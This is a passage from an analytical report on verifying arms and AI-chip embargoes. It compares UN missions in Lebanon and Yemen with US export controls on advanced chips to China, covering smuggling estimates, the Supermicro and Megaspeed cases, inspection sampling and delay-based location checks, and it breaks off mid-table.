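UNIFIL could patrol roads and open country, but it did not enter private property without credible evidence of a breach, such as an imminent attack from that property. The Secretary-General's reports repeated this rule for years. The rule was partly circular, because the best way to get evidence about a building is usually to go inside. In Iraq, UNSCOM could pick any site and demand entry.

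UNIFIL could not always get access to a site, even when it had good evidence. In December 2018 Israel announced that it had found Hezbollah tunnels under the Blue Line, and UNIFIL confirmed that at least two crossed it. When Israel poured liquid cement into one tunnel, UNIFIL saw cement flowing out of an old concrete factory at Kafr Kila, on the Lebanese side. UNIFIL repeatedly asked the Lebanese army for access to the factory and was still waiting in mid-2019.

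A similar rule would protect a small hidden data center better than a large one. Outsiders could notice a large site's power use and cite it to justify a visit, but a thousand chips in a warehouse draw no more power than many ordinary businesses.

Residents and Hezbollah supporters also stopped patrols on the road. Some accused UNIFIL of spying for Israel, as Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. Peacekeepers were also attacked, and in December 2022 gunmen killed an Irish soldier near Aqibiyah. A Lebanese military court later convicted five people.

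By 2026 the Israeli army had become a major obstacle because it occupied much of UNIFIL's area. UNIFIL sends the army requests beforehand that say where patrols and convoys will go, so that it does not fire on them. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026), UNIFIL made 5,273 such requests between 21 February and 20 June 2026, and the Israeli army answered 55% of them. UNIFIL cancelled or postponed 1,354 movements, about a quarter of those it had planned. On the coastal road, Israeli soldiers stopped its patrols and convoys 30 times.

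The Secretary-General's reports describe such incidents in an annex, usually with the date, place and party responsible. Investigations can be quite precise. Seven peacekeepers died in four incidents during those months. UNIFIL attributed two of the deaths to an Israeli tank round, which it identified from fragments, and four to non-state actors, presumably Hezbollah. It had not determined who was responsible for the seventh. Hezbollah denied any part in one of the attacks.

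These records are good evidence of obstruction but not of hidden weapons. Villagers may turn back a patrol because they are hiding rockets or because they dislike foreign soldiers, and a patrol that stays in its base because of shelling learns nothing about either.

### Weapons found after the 2024 ceasefire

Before 2023, UNIFIL learned about some of the most serious breaches by accident or from Israel. In July 2009 an arms depot exploded in the village of Khirbat Silim. The UN's head of peacekeeping told the Security Council that the depot seemed to belong to Hezbollah and that somebody had been actively maintaining it. Israel regularly accused Hezbollah of bringing in weapons and storing them in villages. In his reports, the Secretary-General relayed allegations of arms transfers but usually added that the UN could not substantiate them independently.

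Hezbollah began firing on Israel in October 2023, a day after the Hamas attack. The war that followed left it much weaker, and a ceasefire took effect on 27 November 2024. By May 2025 UNIFIL said it had found more than 225 weapons caches since the ceasefire and referred them to the Lebanese army. Some may date from the war, but probably not most of them. UNIFIL had worked in the same area, with about 10,000 troops, for 17 years before the war.

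UNIFIL had the same 2006 mandate before and after the war, so the mandate's wording alone cannot explain why UNIFIL found so little before the war and so much afterwards. Hezbollah was no longer strong enough to keep everyone out, and Naharnet reports that it did not actively oppose the removal of its weapons from the border area. A new Lebanese government took office in early 2025 and promised to dismantle Hezbollah's positions in the south. A new committee, with members from the United States, France, Lebanon, Israel and UNIFIL, also monitored the ceasefire. These changes all came within a few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But stronger wording in 2006 would probably have achieved little unless someone had been ready to force entry, as the United States was in Iraq.

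The search may also have been less complete than it seemed. In January 2026 the Lebanese army announced that it had removed Hezbollah's caches south of the Litani. On 2 March, Hezbollah attacked Israel with rockets and drones in response to the killing of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's foreign minister wrote to the UN that many of the attacks came from south of the river, and that the first rockets came from a place Israel had repeatedly reported to the Lebanese army. On 7 April a UNIFIL patrol saw a rocket launched close by, near At Tiri, inside the zone. There were therefore weapons in the zone in April, but Hezbollah could have left them there all along or brought them back after January.

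In November 2026 the Israeli army reported weapons stores between 100 and 250 metres from UN positions, according to Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal* (2026). Israel wanted UNIFIL gone and controlled access to much of the area, so the claim needs independent confirmation. It is plausible, though, because peacekeepers could have passed a house every day for years without the right to look inside.

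### Israeli violations

UNIFIL had much better information about Israeli breaches of the resolution, because aircraft show up on radar. In the four months to 20 June 2026, it detected 9,993 violations of Lebanese airspace totaling 12,677 flying hours, an average of more than four aircraft over Lebanon at any moment. Its radars also tracked 52,514 trajectories of shells and rockets from south to north of the Blue Line and 6,929 in the other direction.

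Israel had also breached the resolution before this war. The ceasefire required it to withdraw, but it kept five positions and two "buffer zones" in Lebanon. The United Nations' *Forty-third semi-annual report of the Secretary-General to the Security Council* (2026) gives Lebanon's count of 4,229 Israeli violations between the ceasefire and 13 November 2025. Each side cites the other's breach to justify its own. Israel says it needs troops in Lebanon to protect its northern towns from raids and missiles, while Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, calls the group's weapons legitimate as long as Israel occupies Lebanese land.

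These totals cannot be used to compare the two sides' conduct. A single overflight and a cellar full of missiles both count as violations, but the radar detects most overflights and cannot detect missiles stored in cellars. Counts of compute embargo violations would be biased in the same way if verifiers could track shipments through ports but not chips already inside the country.

### Inspections at sea

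In 2006, UNIFIL's Maritime Task Force began helping Lebanon watch its coast. Its ships hailed passing vessels and referred suspicious ones to the Lebanese authorities, who inspected them. The Lebanese navy has since taken over the hailing too, while the UN ships help train it. By June 2026, the task force was down to two ships.

In the four months to 20 June 2026, the navy hailed 1,716 vessels, inspected 378 of them (22%) and cleared every one. This is weak evidence that no weapons were entering Lebanon, since a smuggler who can use the Syrian border has little reason to risk a port. The navy was also short of ships and surveillance equipment, and temporarily withdrew from its three southernmost coastal radar stations during the fighting.

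On land, Lebanese security forces carried out at least 19 anti-trafficking operations in the same months and seized weapons, ammunition and drugs. A Lebanese security official told the Associated Press that the army now stops weapons shipments within the country but does not raid Hezbollah's storage sites. The army may therefore intercept new weapons but leave the existing stock in place.

### The end of UNIFIL

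In resolution 2790 of 28 August 2025, the UN Security Council extended UNIFIL's mandate for the last time (*Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate*, 2025). UNIFIL must end its operations on 31 December 2026 and withdraw within a year. The vote was unanimous, but the United States and Israel had pressed for the mission to end, while Lebanon wanted it to stay. During the withdrawal, UNIFIL may protect its own people, escort convoys and help protect civilians, but it will no longer monitor the ceasefire across the south.

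UNIFIL still had about 7,500 peacekeepers in Lebanon in late November 2026. Roughly 1,000 are to leave each month, and the withdrawal is expected to last until September 2027, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31* (2026). UNIFIL has to return its positions to the Lebanese authorities. Most are in areas where Israeli forces are present and the Lebanese army is not, so some handovers may take place only on paper.

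The Security Council had not agreed on a successor by then. The United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026) proposes three options.

| | Unarmed observers | Armed troops to protect them | Total, with support units | What the mission could monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 350 | 3,700 | 5,525 | About two thirds of the Blue Line from fixed posts, with patrols up to the Litani |
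| Option 2 | 285 | 1,950 | 3,370 | Parts of the Blue Line, with investigations mostly south of the Litani |
| Option 3 | 215 | 1,250 | 1,980 | Key points on the Blue Line and several kilometres north of it |

In the largest option, each observer would need almost fifteen other people for protection and support. None of the options would do much for the embargo. The UN would report only what member states chose to share, although the Council could add a naval force to help Lebanon watch its coast.

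France is drafting a resolution for a new international force. The United States rejects an extension of UNIFIL and has suggested a civilian force or a private contractor, which Lebanon opposes. Hezbollah says it would accept another UN force but not a contractor. Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, said his country trusts only its own soldiers. The parties disagree about who should verify Hezbollah's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal, which L'Orient Today's *The United States wants to turn the page on UNIFIL* calls the main question in the debate. The ceasefire committee is not an obvious alternative because it suspended its meetings in March 2026.

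### Yemen: checking the ships that ask for clearance

The Houthis took Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014. In April 2015, shortly after a Saudi-led coalition went to war against them, the Security Council adopted resolution 2216, which banned arms supplies to their leaders and forces. A panel of experts, which the Council had created the year before, investigates breaches. The resolution called on states to inspect suspicious Yemen-bound cargo in their territory, including at ports and airports. It did not authorize anyone to search ships on the high seas, as the Council later did off Libya.

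The coalition stopped and searched ships itself. This delayed food and fuel for a country that imports most of its food, and the Houthis call it a blockade. At the request of Yemen's recognized government, the UN set up the Verification and Inspection Mechanism (UNVIM) in Djibouti, across the Red Sea, in 2016. UNVIM was meant to keep weapons out and also to reassure the coalition enough for ordinary trade to flow. It works in four steps:

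1. A shipping company that wants to take commercial cargo to a Houthi-held port on the Red Sea applies for clearance and sends the ship's documents.
2. UNVIM's staff check the papers and the ship's earlier route.
3. If something looks suspicious, inspectors can board the ship and examine the cargo.
4. UNVIM clears the ship, which still needs the coalition's permission to enter port.

UNVIM's clearance process is a reasonable way to check declared traffic, because shipping companies have businesses to protect and cannot unload without clearance. But arms smugglers in small boats do not apply for clearance. UNVIM deals only with ships of more than 100 tons, and it has no inspectors on Yemen's beaches or desert roads. A clean record in Djibouti is therefore very little evidence about arms that enter Yemen by other routes.

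### Small boats and desert roads

Much of what is known about the smuggling comes from armed patrols. In January 2023 the US Navy seized 2,116 assault rifles from a fishing boat on a route between Iran and Yemen. In July 2025 US Central Command announced that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had intercepted about 750 tons of Iranian weapons, including missiles and drone engines, on a traditional wooden cargo boat called a dhow. By weight alone, the same boat could have carried some 4,000 AI servers with more than 30,000 H100 chips.

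Many of these boats fly no flag, so the US Navy can stop them without relying on the embargo, and there is no flag state to object as Turkey did off Libya.

Seizures give only a minimum for the total smuggled. The same seized cargo could result from patrols catching one boat in five or one in fifty. To choose between these estimates, investigators need evidence from the destination, such as the weapons the Houthis fire.

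The panel on Yemen used this kind of evidence in its January 2018 report. It examined the remains of missiles that the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia, concluded that they were of Iranian origin, and found that Iran had breached the embargo by failing to prevent their supply. The panel thought that smugglers had most likely brought the missiles in pieces through eastern Yemen and then overland, though it could not rule out the Red Sea ports. Even a full search of every ship that UNVIM cleared would have missed weapons on the overland route.

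Iran denied supplying the missiles. In February 2018 Russia vetoed a British draft resolution that took up the panel's finding, and the Council then renewed the panel's mandate in a text that did not mention Iran. Russia blocked the finding but let this panel continue, whereas it abolished the panel on North Korea. The supplies continued, and in the autumn of 2024 the panel called the scale of military transfers to the Houthis unprecedented.

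### The Hodeidah mission

Hodeidah, on the Red Sea, is the main port in Houthi territory. At talks in Sweden in December 2018, the Yemeni government and the Houthis agreed to a ceasefire in Hodeidah and to withdraw their forces from the city and from the ports of Hodeidah, Salif and Ras Issa. The Security Council created the UN Mission to Support the Hudaydah Agreement (UNMHA) in January 2019 to oversee the ceasefire and withdrawal.

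UNMHA had observers where UNVIM had none, but their job was to monitor a ceasefire and a withdrawal, not to inspect cargo as UNVIM did. UNMHA also needed permission to move around from the Houthis, who controlled the ports and could send escorts with its patrols. From 2021 the Houthis detained UN staff from time to time, as Gulf News' *UN votes to end mission in Yemeni city of Hodeida* reports, and they still held some in January 2026. The risk of arrest gives observers a strong reason not to look too closely. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the planned withdrawal from the ports never took place, and the mission's output shrank to a monthly bulletin on landmine casualties. Okaz is published in a country at war with the Houthis, and its account leaves out the patrols that UNMHA did carry out.

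In January 2026 the Council extended the mission for a final two months, with China and Russia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of UN Mission to Support Hudaydah Agreement* (2026) summarizes the debate. The United States argued that Houthi obstruction had left UNMHA without a purpose. Denmark credited it with helping to keep the city stable but considered its work untenable now that the Houthis were detaining UN staff. Russia thought that the mission's presence still had a calming effect and that closing it would make talks harder.

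These judgements are compatible because they concern different tasks. UNMHA may well have helped to prevent a battle for the city, but it could never establish whether weapons were entering through the ports. Closing it therefore weakened the embargo little, though it removed neutral observers from a front line. The vote left UNVIM in place because that mission operates at the Yemeni government's request and with donor funding, and does not need the Council to renew a mandate.

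UNMHA ended its operations on 31 March 2026 and passed its remaining tasks to the office of the UN envoy for Yemen. That November, Saudi-led aircraft bombed Hodeidah's port, and the Houthis threatened to strike Jeddah and other Red Sea ports, according to *UN warns against Yemen escalation after Saudi-led air strikes on Hodeidah port* (Massoud, 2026).

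## The US ban on advanced AI chips for China: how much leaks and how it is found

The United States forbids the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. No Security Council veto can end the checks on this ban the way Russia's veto ended the panel on North Korea. But China has no duty to help with the checks, and dealers there can resell banned chips legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered.

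### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Department of Commerce sets the rules, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. The definition of a banned chip has changed several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for chips above set limits on arithmetic speed and on the bandwidth of their connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, which also cover the A800 and H800 |
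| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction, after which China restricted imports of the chip itself |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for high-end chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US companies, and a first rule on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |

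*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, traces how Nvidia designed chips to comply with each version of the US export rules. The 2022 rule did not cover chips with slower connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100. In a year, Chinese customers legally bought the equivalent of roughly 155,000 H100s in these chips, about as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in all of 2024. When the Commerce Department closed this gap, Nvidia developed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but fast memory that makes it good at running trained models. A badly drawn list of banned chips can therefore let in as much compute as smuggling does, and better inspections would not stop these legal sales.

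In December 2025, the US government allowed approved Chinese buyers to purchase the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. Shipping the approved chips would have made verification harder. Any H200 in China is evidence of a breach under a full ban, but once some are legal, verifiers need a list of the licensed chips to tell them from smuggled ones.

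Congress is close to writing a stricter ban into law. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last senator with a say had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act, and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop chipmakers from selling China anything as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Three days earlier, Lau and colleagues had described the ban as permanent. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give US officials a period to negotiate with allies and then direct them to impose controls on foreign toolmakers as well. Congress had yet to publish or pass the final package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

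### Counting at both ends of the trade

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. One counts smuggled chips as they leave the lawful supply chain outside China, and the other counts them as they are sold to users inside China. The two totals should be roughly equal, because a smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold.

The first count starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch took from indictments and press investigations. Together they come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a student with six chips. Supermicro, a US server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, account for 252,000 of the total, or almost nine tenths, so a mistake about either case would change the total a lot.

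Epoch then reduces the figure, since some allegations may be false and some chips never arrived. The owner of Hao Global, a company near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth $160 million, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), but the authorities seized some of them and kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country. Epoch therefore counts only the 1,776 chips that apparently reached China. In the Supermicro case, Epoch assumes that between half and all of the servers went there. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips did.

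Finally, Epoch divides by the share of smuggling it thinks journalists and prosecutors have detected. This gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second count is based on dealers inside China. They have no need to hide from the police, so they advertise, and reporters can ask them what they sell. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an estimate for users who bring in chips without a dealer. The result is about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because there may be many dealers and each may sell a lot.

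Epoch averages the two counts, with more weight on the first. The combined range is narrower than either original range, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two counts are independent. The counts share some evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range. Five of the twelve cases also appear in the resale data, and Epoch acknowledges that some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

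### What the detection rate does to the total

The step from known cases to a total is a single division:

total smuggled = amount in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Known cases involve at most 282,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the total for different detection rates, first if all of this amount reached China and then if only half did.

| Share detected | Total if 282,000 arrived | Total if 141,000 arrived |
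|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,410,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 564,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 235,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 176,000 |

The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%. Differences between low rates matter most, since moving from 10% to 20% halves the total, while moving from 70% to 80% lowers it by only an eighth. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%. The main text of its report gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, which would rule out some of the lowest totals.

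Epoch based the median on estimates for other crimes, which suggest that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because a chip smuggler who gets caught leaves records of earlier sales. This is plausible for a company that bought servers on invoice for two years, but less convincing for the small dealers, who may leave few records.

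Assuming a fixed detection rate can also make better enforcement look like more smuggling. If prosecutors uncover a scheme with 100,000 chips and analysts keep the rate at 25%, the estimated total rises by 400,000, although prosecutors might equally have become better at finding smugglers. Something similar happened with ChinaTalk's model, whose estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro indictment.

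### How the estimates compare

The first detailed estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warns that the sellers' figures are probably unreliable.

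ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and added its own estimate for 2025. Epoch lists the medians side by side, and they differ slightly from the originals because of rounding and conversion.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
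| H100-equivalents in total | | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range of the total | | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are closer when measured in chips than in H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that smugglers brought in more of the newest models, and one B200, a Blackwell chip, does the work of about two and a half H100s. An estimate of total computing power can therefore be far off even if the chip count is correct, if it assumes the wrong models.

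The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS and Epoch used parts of the CNAS model for its resale count. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a much lower estimate by US officials, that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If the officials meant chips they could confirm, their figure is compatible with the others. Otherwise it was probably too low, since prosecutors have since described a single scheme several times larger.

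For a limit on training, the dispute over these estimates matters less than it may seem, because even 25,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months if they were in one place and in working order. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk thinks it is unclear how much of the smuggled compute is usable in large clusters. None of the estimates show whether the chips are in one hall or spread across many small firms.

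### The gap in the customs records

Customs in both the exporting and the importing country should record a shipment. If the importer reports far more than the exporter, someone may have falsely declared the goods when they were exported. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

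The direction of the gap fits smuggling well. A smuggler in Malaysia has good reason to lie about a server bound for China, but the buyer in China has much less reason to, because China does not ban the import. At the prices in Epoch's case list, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the declared values were closer to black-market prices, which are perhaps one and a half to two times as high, the same sum would buy 90,000 to 120,000.

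The gap could have other causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not, but that cannot explain a sixfold difference. China may also list Malaysia as the origin of servers that Malaysia recorded as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong. Such shipments could explain a good part of the gap, and they may be legal. The totals also don't show which servers contained banned chips.

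In Iraq, the UN could match each sale by a number that both buyer and seller reported. China publishes only totals, so outsiders can detect a discrepancy but can't trace it to a shipment or company. They also depend on China to keep publishing. The government now knows that researchers are looking at these import records, and it could hide the discrepancy by changing how it records the imports.

One-sided trade data is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the March 2024 figure. Some of these machines may have continued to China, but Malaysia was also building many data centers, and legitimate imports for them would raise the figures in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of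 Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia planned to tighten its rules. Malaysia has thus been more willing to help than most transit states in the UN cases, perhaps because its data centers depend on American chips.

Researchers who count only individual shipments find very little smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It considers both counts almost certainly too low because they include only chips named explicitly in a document.

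### Supermicro: the right number of servers, but not real ones

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert Supermicro servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and sent many of them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

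Prosecutors allege that the group used thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to mislead Supermicro's auditors in August 2025. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, one of the men used dummies again that December and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the servers. It is not clear that the officer believed him. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the charges became public, and the indictment came about three months after the visit.

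The case has not been fully tested in court. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, and his sentencing is set for September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave the date of Liaw's trial as 2 November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it has been postponed to March 2027. Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many of the servers went to China or what Liaw knew.

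Supermicro is not a defendant. It calls itself a victim and says it is cooperating with the investigation. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) describes a 2024 review in which the company examined eleven export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the rules. If the allegations are true, the scheme was already under way by then, and a board member later helped to deceive the company's compliance staff. When governments leave end-use checks to the seller, the people who supervise the checks may also profit from the sales.

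### Megaspeed: real servers, but too few

Megaspeed is under suspicion because customs records show that it imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia's staff found in its data centers. The Malaysian and Indonesian records show imports of at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia's staff visited the data centers, they catalogued servers with about 86,000 chips, and nobody has alleged that those servers were fake. The difference is some 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, which Epoch converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

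The gap alone does not show that the missing chips are in China. They could be in storage, in transit or at a site the staff did not visit, or Megaspeed could have sold them legally. Installation delays would explain only part of the gap. Crypto News Navigator, a site that relayed Bloomberg's investigation, reports that more than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, most of which had arrived over six months earlier, but that Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand of them.

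Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The company could settle much of the matter by showing where the 50,000 chips are. If it did, the case would be a false alarm, like some that UN panels have left uncorrected.

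The US government was slow to act. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six others on its Entity List until 23 November 2026. The listing means they need a licence, which Commerce will probably refuse. A criminal investigation continues.

The effect of listing Megaspeed is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the listing omits a clause on foreign-made goods. The omission could matter because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson disagreed, telling Gulf News in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal wherever the chip was made. BIS is probably right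 about the most advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them worldwide.

Inspectors need to examine each server closely and also check the number of servers against a total from records that the company does not control. A count alone would not have exposed the Supermicro scheme if the warehouse held the expected number of dummies. At Megaspeed, close examination would not have revealed the gap, because the servers there were real.

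### How many racks to open

Nobody can test every server in a large data center, so inspectors take a random sample. If they want to know whether any of the racks are fake, the chance that they find at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − share of fakes × chance that a check recognizes a fake)^number of checks

Suppose a site has 1,000 racks and 100 are fake. If inspectors choose 30 at random and each check reliably tells a real rack from a fake one, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). The size of the site hardly matters, since 30 checks would work almost as well at a site with 10,000 racks and 1,000 fakes. But the chance drops quickly if there are fewer fakes or if the checks are poor.

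| Chance that a check recognizes a fake | 100 fakes in 1,000 | 10 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 26% |
| 50% | 79% | 14% |
| 10% | 26% | 3% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

To find one of only ten fakes with 95% probability, inspectors would have to check about 260 racks, even with a perfect test.

If prosecutors are right, nearly every server in the warehouse in the Supermicro case was a dummy, so one good test would have been more useful than a larger sample. A visitor who only compared labels with a list could have checked every server without learning anything. The middle rows of the table also overstate such a visitor's chance of finding a fake, because the formula treats each check as independent. A copy that passes a visual check once will usually pass thirty times. Inspectors would have to switch on the machines they select and run a computation on the chips, which is slower and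 requires power, equipment and trained staff.

The inspectors also have to choose the racks themselves, without notice. On the Aya 1 off Libya, sailors opened six of 332 containers. If inspectors at a data center open a similarly small share of the racks, the company has an incentive to steer them to ones that would pass. A firm with two sites could also move real servers between them and show the same ones at both, unless inspectors visit both sites on the same day or record the identity of each chip.

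### Few inspectors for a large trade

BIS has to do this work worldwide, and for much more than chips. Its budget in 2025 was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. CNAS estimates that about $55 million a year goes to enforcing export controls. That is less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported chip deals, and about 2% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. This budget had shrunk after inflation, even though BIS took on new controls on AI chips and on trade with Russia in 2022. CNAS calls the bureau under-resourced and sees this as one reason smuggling is so common and so hard to measure, though these figures do not show how many sites its officers can visit in a year.

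The November 2026 licence requirement for five more countries will probably add to the workload. BIS can refuse a licence without sending anyone abroad, but if it grants one, somebody should later check that the chips are where the buyer said. That check requires an officer abroad and the consent of both the host government and the company.

A lack of money limits enforcement, and trade policy may too. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, and had held off on listing several Chinese companies. In the same period, the government was approving H200 sales to China. An agency may be less eager to look for smuggled chips when its government wants to sell chips to the same country. House Democrats are investigating how Commerce handled the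 Megaspeed case, and a department spokesman has said it followed proper procedure.

CNAS suggests that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves to another country or changes owner, which would create something like the record the UN kept for Iraq. It also proposes rewards for informants, who receive between 10% and 30% of the penalty in the US programme for reporting financial fraud. Rewards could help a small agency a great deal, because a smuggling scheme can involve many people who could report it, such as brokers, drivers and warehouse staff.

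Earlier tips would be especially valuable for stopping a training run. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025. At the average price in the Supermicro case, they had the computing capacity of almost 29,000 H100s, and together they could have done 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Even if installation had taken two months, a training run of that size would have ended before the Commerce officer's visit in December.

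## Checking where a chip is after it has been sold

End-use checks are slow because somebody has to travel to the data center. Researchers and members of the US Congress want to check chips' locations remotely by timing how quickly each chip responds to a signal. A fast response is good evidence that a chip is still near where its owner says it is. The method is much less useful for finding a chip that has disappeared.

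### How a reply time becomes a distance

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places, and on a secret key inside each chip. A check takes four steps:

1. A landmark near the chip's declared location sends it a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and confirms the signature with the chip's public key. Anyone can use this second key to check a signature, but nobody can use it to forge one.
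4. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old reply as a fresh one. The landmark times the reply on its own clock, so the chip's clock does not matter.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fiber. The signal has to go out and come back, which leaves 100 km of distance for each millisecond:

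greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

Suppose a company has bought chips for a data center in Singapore. If a chip answers a landmark there in 2 ms, it is within about 200 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least about 26 ms by cable. Part of the route might be a radio link, which is faster than cable, so a cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead. A 2 ms reply would then put the chip within 300 km, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 ms.

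| Fastest reply to a landmark in Singapore | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | Singapore or just across the border |
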